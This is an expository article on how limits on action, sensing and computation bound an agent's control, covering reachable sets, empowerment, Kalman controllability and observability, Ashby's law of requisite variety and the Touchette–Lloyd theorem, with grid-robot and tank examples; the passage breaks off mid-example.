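# How limits on action, sensing and computation bound an agent's control of the world

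## What it means for an agent to steer the world

An agent is anything that acts in an environment: a person, a dog, a robot, a trading program, a company. It steers the world to the extent that what happens next depends on what it does. Every agent's control is limited because it can take only some actions, its sensors register only part of what is going on, and working out what to do takes time, memory and energy. Several disciplines study these limits using a small set of shared concepts. Control theory, the engineering science behind thermostats and autopilots, studies which conditions a controller can bring about and maintain. Information theory measures, in bits, how much a sensor reading or an action can convey. Complexity theory deals with the time and memory needed to compute a good plan, and thermodynamics with the energy that acting and computing consume. Agent foundations, a younger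 field, studies what an agent is.

### States, actions and policies

The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* splits an agent into a body and a controller. Sensors in the body turn light, sound or bumps into *observations* for the controller, and actuators turn the controller's commands into *actions*. Both conversions are imperfect. A robot told to drive due east at one metre per second will go roughly east at roughly that speed, because it has momentum and its actuators are noisy and slow.

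A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, at the level of detail the model uses. *Agent Design Space*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a thermostat with two internal conditions (off, heating) in a house with three (cold, comfortable, hot), which makes six states. These states leave out nearly everything about the house but are enough for deciding when to heat. The number of states grows quickly as a model includes more facts, and thirty true-or-false facts already yield more than a billion states. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the world passes through over a period of time, and the *horizon* is the number of time steps over which we consider the agent's influence.

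A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history of observations. Under a *blind policy*, actions are independent of the state of the world, as when a washing machine runs its programme whatever is in the drum. Engineers call this open-loop control. Under a *sighted policy*, actions depend on information about the state, which engineers call closed-loop or feedback control. A policy can be defined mathematically over the entire history, but a real controller has only its current observation and whatever its memory retains, so it cannot implement some policies.

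The *reachable set* contains every state that an agent can get to from a given state within the horizon, using some sequence of allowed actions. LaValle (2020), in *Reachable set*, gives the example of a point moving in a plane. If every move must take the point at least partly to the right, it can reach all the positions to the right of its start, but no others. If it can move in any direction at a speed of up to one unit, it can eventually reach any position. LaValle (2020), in *Time-limited reachable set*, shows that by time t this second point can have reached only positions within a disc of radius t around its start.

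### A robot on a grid

One example is a robot on a board of 8 by 8 cells. At each step it can stay where it is or move one cell left, right, up or down. One version of the board has walls around it, and a robot that drives into a wall stays put. In the other version, the edges wrap around, so a robot that leaves on the right comes back in on the left of the same row. The state is the robot's cell, so both versions have 64 states.

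Let the horizon be two steps, and let the robot stand at least two steps from any wall. It has 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences to choose from, but many of them end in the same place: left-then-up and up-then-left, for instance. Counting cells instead of sequences gives the robot's own cell, 4 cells at distance one and 8 at distance two, so 13 in all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, use the same five actions on an infinite board and give the general count for n steps, 2n² + 2n + 1. (Because the robot may stay put, any cell it can reach early is also a cell it can occupy at the end. "Within n steps" and "after n steps" therefore pick out the same cells.)

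If the robot has energy for only one move, and staying in place uses no energy, its reachable set on the same board over the same two-step horizon shrinks from 13 cells to 5. Walls also shrink the reachable set. With energy for two moves, a robot on the walled board can reach 13 cells only if it starts from one of the 16 central cells, and from a corner it can reach 6. On the wrapping board it can reach 13 from any cell.

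| Moves available | Far enough from walls, or anywhere on the wrapping board | Corner of the walled board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 3 cells (1.58 bits) |
| 2 | 13 cells (3.70 bits) | 6 cells (2.58 bits) |
| 3 | 25 cells (4.64 bits) | 10 cells (3.32 bits) |

The figures in bits are base-2 logarithms of the number of cells. They let readers compare what an agent can do with what it knows, and they are based on four quantities from information theory.

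The *entropy* of a variable X measures uncertainty about its value and is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If X has N equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ N. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of the 64 cells, the entropy of its position is 6 bits.

*Mutual information*, written I(X;A), is the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. It equals the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains once A is known. If the robot's position has 6 bits of entropy, a sensor that reports only its row leaves eight equally likely cells, or 3 bits, so the sensor provides 3 bits of information about the position.

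*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)). If q is uniform over all 64 cells where the robot might be and p is uniform over 13 of them, D(p‖q) is log₂(64/13), or 2.30 bits. The divergence depends on the order of the distributions. In this example D(q‖p) is infinite, because some cells with positive probability under q have zero probability under p.

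*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and its output, over all ways of choosing the input. An actuator that reverses a left-or-right command one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for an actuator that never errs.

The robot shows why the definition uses the largest value. The input is its two actions, and the output is its final cell. If it picks each of its five actions with equal probability, 5 of the 25 possible sequences return it to its starting cell but only 1 takes it two cells to the left, and the mutual information is 3.54 bits. Choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely raises this to the capacity, 3.70 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 13. Klyubin and colleagues call the capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations *empowerment*. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) states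 that when the actions fully determine the outcome, with everything else about the situation fixed, capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. Noise lowers the capacity below this value, as with the erring actuator, which has two reachable outcomes but only about half a bit of control.

### Possible, reachable, achievable on purpose

"The agent can bring about state s" has three readings, each stricter than the one before.

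In the loosest sense, s is *possible* if the dynamics of the world, the rules by which one state follows another, allow it. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) gives the example "Hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the soil and climate permit it, even if nobody intends to grow them. In a stricter sense, s is *reachable* if some sequence of actions leads to it from the present state. For a robot in one corner of the walled board with a horizon of two steps, the opposite corner is possible but not reachable, because it is 14 moves away. Finally, s is *achievable on purpose* if the agent has a policy leading to s that it can find and carry out with the information it has.

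A state can be reachable even though an agent cannot reliably bring it about, because the agent doesn't know which action leads there. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) gives the example of a traveller at a fork in the road. She knows from a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. The world is therefore in one of two possible states, and she knows that in each of them some action takes her to prosperity. But she lacks the one bit of information that would distinguish the two states, so any policy of hers must treat them alike. Always going left fails in one state, always going right fails in the other, and tossing a fair coin fails half the time in both. By a theorem of control theory, any extra reduction in uncertainty that an agent gains by using observations is at most the information it has about the state.

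Naumov and Tao then change the roads so that left leads to prosperity in both states. The traveller still can't tell which state she is in, but she now knows how to reach prosperity. Her ignorance keeps her from an outcome only when the states she can't tell apart require different actions to reach it.

At the original fork, some action works in each state, but she needs a single action that works in all of them. The second condition is stronger, though the two differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, uses the stronger condition to define knowing how. An agent knows how to reach a goal, given some condition, if a single sequence of actions is sure to succeed from every state that meets the condition. A doctor facing one symptom with two possible causes, each with its own treatment, does not know how to cure the patient in this sense, and the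 wrong treatment may kill. But going right and then up will take a person lost on one of Wang's floor plans to safety from every place she might be, even if she never finds out where she was.

The walled board has the same property. Seven moves left and seven moves down put the robot in the bottom-left corner from any of the 64 cells, even without a sensor. On the wrapping board, those 14 moves shift every possible starting cell by the same amount, so a robot that had 64 possible positions still has 64. From any cell, it can reach 13 cells within two steps, but it cannot aim for a particular one. Csaky proves that there are environments where an agent has arbitrarily many bits of control while its observations carry no information about the hidden state, and others where it identifies the hidden state perfectly and controls nothing.

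*Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, 2022), which models voting systems, requires a strategy to be *uniform*, meaning that it prescribes the same action in states the agent cannot distinguish. The paper distinguishes two standards of success. An agent has *objective* ability if the strategy succeeds from the actual state, and *subjective* ability if it succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. Suppose a traveller cannot tell which of two roads leads to prosperity. "Go left" is a uniform strategy, and if the left road happens to be the good one, she has the objective ability to reach prosperity. Uniformity alone therefore doesn't rule out lucky guesses, so the subjective standard better fits the idea of steering the world on purpose. Requiring certain success is still a choice, and one could instead record the probability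 of success, which is one half if she picks a road by coin toss.

An agent also has to remember information to use it. In another of Naumov and Tao's cases, the traveller chooses the step that determines which version of the fork she reaches, but she forgets her choice, so she is as stuck as before when she arrives.

The agent must also be able to *find* the policy. In Schwarz's example, Maisy wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, 448-961-5237. Nothing prevents her from dialling those digits, so in Schwarz's terms she can open the safe "effectively" but not "transparently". She lacks ten digits of information about the world, or about 33 bits. In *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), Boris, an average chess player, may have a winning strategy against Bobby, in the sense that the rules and the position guarantee one, but be unable to work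 it out. He can already see the whole board, so he needs more computation rather than the better sensor that would help Maisy. Time makes this worse, since, as *Agent Design Space* puts it, there may be little use in spending ten minutes to work out what was best ten minutes ago.

An agent can also know a policy without being able to carry it out. Wang mentions the pianist with a broken arm, who still knows how to play but cannot.

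### Agents inside the world they act on

The definitions so far draw a clean line between agent and world. No real agent is separate from its world in this way, so agent foundations studies *embedded agents*. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller and a screen and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings, and she can reason about and alter herself. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. In the usual account of learning, an agent starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the true one and rules out those its observations contradict. Emmy cannot start with such a list, because the true hypothesis is too large for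 her to store.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, is an Alexei, an agent separate from its environment. It weighs every environment that a program can compute or at least approximate from below, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute or approximate AIXI itself in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the agent's hypotheses, so theorems that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct repair, letting the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They prove that an adversary who picks the actions can keep this version from learning a trivial environment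 in which the reward equals the action. Whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself is an open question, and a normalised variant does learn deterministic environments.

Being smaller than the world also restricts which policies an agent can have. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, model the agent as a machine that occupies a finite part of a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change colour by a local rule. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are always input-output sequences it cannot produce. For example, a machine with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 internal states, so it cannot read an arbitrary 11-bit string, of which there are 2,048, and then repeat it.

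Even "reachable" is hard to define for a fully embedded agent, because a reachable set compares what would follow from different actions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) includes a description in which actions and observations together form one process with no outside input. Such a description predicts a single stream of actions and leaves nothing to vary. *Embedded Agency* gives a small example of the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take a five-dollar bill divides by zero if it calculates the value of taking a ten by conditioning on taking it.

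A workable compromise is to keep the boundary between agent and world but make everything that crosses it finite. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) gives an agent separate capacities for observing, updating its internal state and acting, all of which can change over time, partly under the agent's own control. Allowing for these changes matters for any physical agent. *Boundedly rational agents* lists, among the actions open to an agent inside nature, some that alter its own sensors, actuators or computing hardware. A robot that drives off a ledge and breaks a wheel changes both its current state and the states it can reach afterwards.

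## How actuators limit the states an agent can reach

Control theorists can work out exactly which states an agent can reach when the system it acts on is *linear*. In a linear system, the rate of change of the state is a weighted sum of the state's own components and the agent's inputs:

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the state, x′ is its rate of change, and u is the list of inputs, such as forces or flow rates. The matrix A describes how the system changes without inputs, and B describes how the inputs act on it. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes the state as the least information about the past needed to predict the past's effect on the future. For a cart on a frictionless track, the state is two numbers, position and velocity.

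### The rank test

IEEE's *Controllability* dates the concept to Kalman's work in 1960. Gilbert (1963) quotes Kalman's definition, under which a system is *controllable* if some control action can take it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time.

The test for controllability is easiest to follow in discrete time, where x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). Start the system at zero. After one step the state is Bu(0), so the agent can reach only combinations of the columns of B. After two steps the state is ABu(0) + Bu(1). This adds the columns of AB, because the system's own dynamics have now acted once on the first input. Each further step adds another block of columns, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. Later steps add nothing new, since Aⁿ is always a combination of lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). The *controllability matrix* collects these blocks side by side:

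[B  AB  A²B  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The states that the agent can reach from zero are the linear combinations of the controllability matrix's columns, and they make up the *reachable subspace*. Its dimension is the rank of the matrix, the number of independent columns. If the rank is n, the number of state variables, the agent can reach every state.

LTH's *Linear Systems* (2019), a lecture from Lund University's engineering faculty, proves that the same test works in continuous time. Suppose the input never affects some weighted sum of the state's components, with weights p. Then the sum's response to a brief pulse and all derivatives of that response are zero at all later times. At time zero, they are pᵀB, pᵀAB, pᵀA²B and so on, which can all be zero only if the columns of the controllability matrix do not span the whole space. In that case, one can choose new coordinates in which the input does not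 affect part of the state.

For a cart of mass 1, B is (0, 1), because a force changes the velocity directly. AB is (1, 0), because velocity changes position. The two columns are linearly independent, so a single force can control both position and velocity.

Now suppose one pump fills two identical tanks at equal rates. If neither tank leaks, A is zero and B is (1, 1). The columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so its rank is 1. If the levels start at 3 and 1, the pump can raise them to 4 and 2, or to 10 and 8, but they will always differ by 2. In LTH's version, each tank leaks at a rate equal to its level. The columns become (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the rank is still 1. The difference now shrinks on its own, from 2 to 0.74 after one unit of time, and the pump can't change how fast it shrinks.

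If the second tank leaks twice as fast as the first, the columns are (1, 1) and (−1, −2), which are independent, so the system is controllable. The agent can adjust the two levels separately by timing its pumping, because water pumped in early has largely left the second tank while much of it remains in the first. One pump can control any number of leaking tanks in this sense, as long as it feeds every tank and no two leak at the same rate. For a similar reason, a person balancing two sticks on one hand can control both only if the sticks differ in length.

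A second pump doesn't always solve the problem of identical tanks. In another of the lecture's examples, one pump feeds the first and second of three identical tanks, and the other feeds the second and third. Neither pump can change the first level minus the second plus the third, because each adds as much to this sum as it takes away.

### Why "controllable" is weaker than it sounds

Controllability concerns the state at one final moment. LTH lists stronger definitions that control theorists did not adopt, for example that the agent can make any state an equilibrium or produce any trajectory. The cart meets neither definition. A force can bring it to position 5 with velocity 3, but it can't stay at position 5 while moving, and no force can make it move right while its velocity points left.

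The rank test also assumes that inputs can have any size and either sign. If the pump for the two tanks with different leak rates cannot run backwards, and both tanks start empty, the agent cannot reach any state in which the faster-leaking tank is fuller than the other.

Even with inputs of both signs, some states may cost far more than others. The *controllability Gramian* measures this. In discrete time it is the sum, over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … in the horizon,

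W = Σ (AᵗB)(AᵗB)ᵀ.

*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives the least energy needed to take the system from zero to a state x as xᵀW⁻¹x. "Energy" here means the sum of the squared inputs, which need not match the energy in joules. For other starting points, *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) replaces x with the gap between the target and the state the system would drift to without control, so reaching that drift state takes no energy.

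Raising one tank alone takes far more energy when the two tanks leak at nearly the same rate. Here the levels and the pump rate are measured as deviations from their normal values, so inputs can be negative, and time is unlimited. With leak rates of 1 and 2, raising both tanks by one unit takes an energy of 6, and raising only the first takes 18. With leak rates of 1 and 1.01, the figures are about 4 and about 81,000. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, makes the same point about an electrical circuit in which one input cannot set a voltage and a current independently. A small drift in the resistances makes the circuit controllable, but controlling it takes a very large input because it is still close to being uncontrollable.

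This matters for networks, where the yes-or-no test is easy to pass. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that if every node in a network influences itself and can influence every other, directly or through intermediate nodes, then for almost any connection strengths an agent can control the whole network from a single node. They also give an example of a controllable network that is nearly impossible to control in practice. The nodes form a chain in which each passes half its value to the next, and the agent acts only on the first. A push of size 1 arrives at node n with size 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so setting that node to 1 takes a push of 2ⁿ⁻¹ and an energy of 4ⁿ⁻¹. The energy needed is about 262,000 for the 10th node and about 275 billion for the 20th.

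They also prove a general bound on the energy needed to reach the hardest target at distance 1 from zero. Consider a network of 100 nodes with symmetric connections, in which every independent pattern of activity shrinks by at least half at each step. An agent acting on 10 nodes needs energy of at least about 197,000 to reach the hardest target. If it acts on 50 nodes, the bound falls to 3. Adding actuators can therefore help an agent greatly even if the system was already controllable. According to *Controlling network dynamics*, an agent can also reduce the energy by several orders of magnitude if it steers only a chosen subset of nodes to target values.

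*A practical guide to methodological considerations* (2019) reports that linear models of structural brain networks are controllable from any single region, but that reaching some target states may require enormous energy. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) finds that, for stable networks, the energy required quickly falls as the time available grows, but levels off above zero.

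Real actuators also have a maximum force. Suppose an agent has time T to move a cart of mass 1 that must start and end at rest, and the force on the cart can be at most 1 in either direction. At time t the cart's speed is at most t, because it started at rest, and at most T − t, because it must still be able to stop. The distance covered is the area under the speed curve, which is at most the area of a triangle with base T and height T/2, or T²/4. The cart covers this maximum distance if the agent accelerates it at full force for half the time and brakes at full force for the other half. It can travel 25 metres in 10 seconds and 100 metres in 20 seconds. Without the force limit, it could cover any distance in any time.

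A limit on force and a limit on energy rule out different plans. The full-force plan for moving the cart 25 metres in 10 seconds has an energy of 10. The least-energy plan needs only 7.5, but it begins with a force of 1.5, which the actuator can't produce. The cart can travel any distance given enough time, but extra time doesn't remove the limits on every system. If a tank leaks at a rate equal to its level and the pump's maximum rate is 1, the level will never rise from zero to above 1.

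### States that can be left but not regained

In a continuous-time linear system with unlimited inputs, an agent can reach every state from zero exactly when it can bring every state back to zero. In discrete time, an agent may be able to bring every state to zero but not reach every state from zero. Lecture notes from Purdue University describe a system with two state variables that falls to zero within two steps if the agent does nothing. If the system starts at zero, no input can make the second variable nonzero. The notes add that the two abilities always go together when the state matrix A is invertible, meaning that the previous state can be worked out from the present state and the input. Where the dynamics merge several states into one, an agent may be able to leave a state but not return to it.

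A linear approximation can understate or overstate which states a nonlinear system can reach. A car has two inputs, speed and steering, and at least three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. The linear approximation around a parked car fails the rank test because no small input moves the car sideways. Drivers can still move a car sideways by going forwards and backwards with the wheels turned, as they do when they parallel park. Without a reverse gear, the car could enter a narrow dead-end alley but couldn't leave it.

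If turnstiles between the fourth and fifth columns of the robot's walled board let it through only from left to right, a robot in the left half can reach all 64 cells given enough time. Once it passes a turnstile, it can reach only the 32 cells in the right half, so it loses one of its six bits in a single move. With no time limit, a one-way move never adds states to the reachable set, because any state the robot can reach after the move was already reachable through it.

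### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In these examples, only the agent disturbed the system. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) studied the case where a disturbance comes first and the agent has to compensate for it. He modeled this as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance D determines the row, then the regulator R sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. R's goal is to keep the outcomes within an acceptable set, as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature within a few degrees whatever the weather.

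Ashby assumes that different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response, so no column contains the same outcome twice. If there are r disturbances and c responses, a strategy for R marks r entries, one in each row. An outcome can appear at most c times in the table, once per column, so the marked entries must include at least r/c different outcomes. With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 8 outcomes remain. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 6 and the responses a variety of 3, so at least 3 bits of variation remain uncontrolled. Ashby calls this the *law of requisite variety* and sums it up as "variety can destroy variety".

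The robot on the wrapping board can achieve this minimum. Suppose a disturbance can drop it into any of the 64 cells, and it responds by moving 0 to 7 cells to the left. Any given shift takes different starting cells to different final cells, so Ashby's assumption holds. If the robot can see where it has landed, it can always reach the first column, but it can't change its row, so 8 outcomes remain.

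The law rests on counting, so no invention can get around it where the assumption holds, but it gives only a minimum. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition for a system to be effective. If all 512 entries in a table of 64 disturbances and 8 responses are different, the disturbances will lead to 64 different outcomes whatever R does. The table may also contain no acceptable outcome for some disturbance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heater too weak to warm a room during a blizzard and treats this as a lack of variety, but such a heater could have a thousand settings and still have none that warms the room.

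Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also argue that a single count of a system's behaviours is too crude, because the number depends on the level of detail at which one describes the system. In their generalised law, a system must match the relevant variety of its environment at every scale. A thousand people bailing out separate boats can respond in a great many ways, but they may still be unable to act together to hold back a flood.

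Even under this law, an agent can need fewer responses than there are disturbances, because one response may work for several disturbances. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one of three guests. The first drinks sherry or wine, the second gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits the first and third guests and gin suits the second, so two drinks are enough for three guests.

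Structure in the world can also do part of the regulating. On the walled board, seven moves to the left bring the robot to the first column from any cell. This single response reduces the possible outcomes to 8, which took eight responses on the wrapping board. This doesn't violate the law, because the walls break its assumption by sending all 8 cells of each row to the same place. Ashby extends the law to such cases: if an outcome can appear up to k times in a column of the table, the minimum number of outcomes is r/(kc), which here is 64/(8 × 1) = 8. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls the contribution of k *buffering*. For example, a tortoise's shell protects it from many different blows without any response from the tortoise, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust.

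Ashby also derives the law in terms of entropy, which brings out why the fencer has to watch his opponent. Write E for the outcome, and let H(E|R) be the average uncertainty about E once R is known. The assumption now becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that knowing the response leaves at least as much uncertainty about the outcome as about the disturbance. Knowing R cannot increase the average uncertainty about E, so

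H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(R;D).

The regulator can reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at most the information its responses carry about the disturbance. Eight responses can carry up to 3 bits. But if the robot on the wrapping board picks its shift at random, its shifts carry none, and all 6 bits of uncertainty about its final cell remain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* draws a related distinction between *intrinsic* variety (what a system can do) and *effective* variety (what it will do), and applies Ashby's law to effective variety.

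### Noisy actuators

Random variation can also enter through the agent's own actuators. Touchette and Lloyd's definition of control in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* accounts for this. A system is *perfectly controllable* at a state x if, for every target state x′, some control c takes it from x to x′ with probability 1.

They prove that this is equivalent to two conditions on entropy. There must be some way of choosing controls at random, given x, such that

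- every target state x′ has a probability above zero, and
- H(X′|x,C) = 0, so that anyone who knows x and the chosen control C also knows the next state X′.

If the system is perfectly controllable, each target has at least one control that leads to it with certainty. Choosing at random among such controls, with at least one included for each target, satisfies both conditions. Conversely, if a target has a probability above zero, at least one of the controls in use can lead to it. Under the second condition the control determines the outcome, so that control must lead to the target every time.

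The same random choice of settings has to meet both conditions. Suppose a switch has one setting that always turns a lamp off and another that turns it on or off at random. Using only the first setting removes all uncertainty about the result, but making both results possible requires sometimes using the second, which leaves the result uncertain. The lamp is not perfectly controllable, because neither setting reliably turns it on.

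Touchette and Lloyd call the uncertainty H(X′|x,C) the *control loss*. For the left-or-right actuator that errs one time in ten, the loss is 0.47 bits, the amount by which its capacity falls short of 1 bit. Touchette (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, gives an extreme case in which the agent can leave a bit as it is or flip it, but noise then flips the result with probability one half. The bit ends up as 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does, so the loss is 1 bit and the agent has no control.

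The control loss, averaged over starting states and minimised over ways of choosing controls, never exceeds the entropy of the noise. Touchette and Lloyd show that it is zero exactly when the noise gives no information about the next state beyond what the present state and the control give. They describe this condition as necessary and sufficient for perfect controllability, but it is sufficient only if the agent can also reach every state. For example, a lamp with cut wires has zero control loss because it stays dark whatever the noise, but an agent cannot turn it on.

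Without noise, a bit that an agent can either leave alone or flip is perfectly controllable, because from either value one action gives 0 and the other gives 1. But an agent that wants the bit to be 0 must know its present value to choose the right action.

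## How sensing limits what an agent can achieve on purpose

Suppose an agent wants to set a bit to 0 by flipping it or leaving it alone. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent's sensor misreads it one time in ten. If the agent flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, the bit ends up as 0 nine times out of ten. Touchette shows that the information from such a sensor, here 0.53 bits, equals the drop in the bit's entropy, from 1 bit to 0.47. If the actuator also fails one time in ten, the bit ends up wrong 18% of the time and its entropy drops by only 0.32 bits.

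### Observability

Control theorists call a system *observable* if an agent that knows its own inputs can work out the system's state from sensor readings taken over a finite time. Kalman introduced the concept along with controllability, and the tests for the two mirror each other. In a linear system, let the sensor reading be y = Mx, where the matrix M selects or combines components of the state. In discrete time and without inputs, the first reading is Mx(0), the second MAx(0) and the third MA²x(0). Each reading adds equations for the same unknown, x(0), but those after the nth add no new information. The system is therefore observable exactly when the blocks M, MA, …, MAⁿ⁻¹, stacked vertically, form a matrix of rank n. Known inputs don't change the test, because the agent can subtract their effect from the readings.

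A sensor that measures a cart's position makes the cart observable, because changes in position reveal its velocity. A speedometer alone does not make it observable, because two carts that start in different places and always move at the same speed give identical readings.

Now suppose a gauge shows only the total amount of water in two leaking tanks. If both tanks lose the same fraction of their water each minute, the total falls in the same way however the water is divided, so the agent can't work out the two levels from the gauge. If the second tank loses twice as large a fraction as the first, the total falls faster when more of the water is in the second tank, and the agent can calculate both levels from a series of readings.

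Like the test for controllability, this test doesn't measure how hard the task is. One unit of water could start in either the first tank or the second. With leak rates of 1 and 2, the totals in these two cases differ by up to 0.25 units. With rates of 1 and 1.01, they never differ by more than 0.004 units, so a gauge with an error of 0.01 can't show which tank holds the water.

Touchette and Lloyd use a stricter definition that concerns a single reading. A state is *perfectly observable* if no two of its values can produce the same reading, so no entropy remains in the state once the agent has read the sensor. The sensor can still be noisy. For example, it may pick at random between two readings for each value, and the agent will always learn the value as long as no two values share a reading. When a system is both perfectly observable and perfectly controllable, an agent can with certainty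 bring it to any state the agent chooses.

### Steering beliefs

Most agents have to piece the state together from a history of actions and observations. The *belief state* is the probability distribution over states given that history. After taking action a and observing o, an agent with belief b updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′) Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum over all old states s uses the dynamics to turn the old belief into a prediction of the new state. The factor P(o|s′) then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a robot that doesn't know where it is on the 8 by 8 board gives each cell a probability of 1/64. If it reads its row, it then gives each of the eight cells in that row a probability of 1/8.

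An agent that acts on its belief can act differently from one that acts on the latest sensor reading. Suppose a bit is 0 with probability 99%, and a sensor that is wrong one time in ten reads 1. The probability that the bit is 1 is still only 1 in 12, so an agent that wants a 0 should leave it alone. An agent that flipped the bit whenever the sensor read 1 would raise the bit's entropy from 0.08 to 0.47 bits.

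The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future, and the agent can calculate it with a correct model and enough computing power. An agent that can't see the state can therefore treat its beliefs as the states of a new problem, in which it always knows the current state. The goal "reach the home cell" becomes "reach a belief that puts nearly all its probability on the home cell". The new problem is far larger, because the board has 64 cells but there are infinitely many possible beliefs about them. Even the beliefs that are uniform over some set of cells number about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

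An agent's actions now affect both the world and what the agent will find out. Suppose one cell of the wrapping board has a mark on the floor, and the robot can sense only whether it is standing on the mark. If it stays put, its first reading gives it 0.12 bits of information about its position on average, and later readings add nothing. If it follows a route that passes through every cell, it finds the mark within 63 moves and can work out where it started from the number of moves, which gives it all 6 bits. Many of those moves may take it away from its destination, but it needs them to know which way to go.

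The data-processing inequality, a standard result, shows that no calculation on a sensor reading can increase the information the reading carries about the state. Computation therefore cannot make up for a poor sensor unless the agent has another source of information. Touchette notes that a controller that never observes the system, but calculates its present state from knowledge of its past, still has information about the state and so counts as sighted.

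### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The theorem that limits what an agent can do with such information uses three variables. X is the state before the agent acts, A is its action and Y is the state afterwards. The dynamics give the probability of each Y for every combination of X and A, and the policy gives the probability of each A for every X. A policy is blind if I(X;A) = 0. Write ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) for the drop in entropy. Then every policy satisfies

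ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X;A),

where ΔH(best blind) is the largest drop that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution of X.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, first derived this from the conservation of entropy in a closed system. Their later paper has a more direct proof, which *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, goes through step by step:

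1. Take one action a and consider only the occasions on which the agent chooses it. On those occasions, the initial state has the distribution P(x|a), which may be much narrower than P(x).
2. What happens next is exactly what would happen if a blind policy that always takes a started from P(x|a). The drop H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) is therefore at most ΔH(best blind).
3. Averaging over all the actions the agent takes gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH(best blind).
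4. Knowing the action cannot increase average uncertainty about the result, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH(best blind).
5. Adding I(X;A), which equals H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides gives the theorem.

Sensing sorts the possible states into groups, and the agent applies one fixed action to each group. Touchette and Lloyd prove that choosing among actions at random never helps a blind policy, so checking fixed actions is enough to find the blind term. If no fixed action can reduce entropy, the blind term is zero and the limit has the same form as Ashby's law.

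The theorem concerns H(Y), the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which action the agent took. A robot that knows its cell on the wrapping board and then moves at random still knows where it is, but it hasn't steered itself anywhere. Low entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient, since the lamp with cut wires has zero entropy and the agent can't control it.

An agent can waste the information its sensor provides. Suppose a cart's position has a normal distribution around a target, and the sensor has a normally distributed error with the same variance. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the position. If the agent moves the cart toward the target by the full distance the sensor shows, the sensor's error becomes the cart's new distance from the target, so the position is as uncertain as before. If the agent moves it by half that distance, the variance halves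 and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most the theorem allows. Touchette and Lloyd trace the loss to step 4 of the proof. The final position still depends statistically on the correction after a full correction, but not after a half correction.

### Why the blind term covers every starting distribution

The theorem would be false if it compared a sighted agent with a blind agent that faces the same initial distribution. Touchette gives an example that at first seems to contradict the theorem. A particle is equally likely to be in any of N cells in a box, and the agent's sensor shows only whether it is in the left or the right half. The agent can compress either half with a piston. If it compresses the left half and the particle is there, the particle ends up in the leftmost cell. If the particle is in the right half, it becomes equally likely to be anywhere in the box. Compressing the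 right half has the mirror-image effect.

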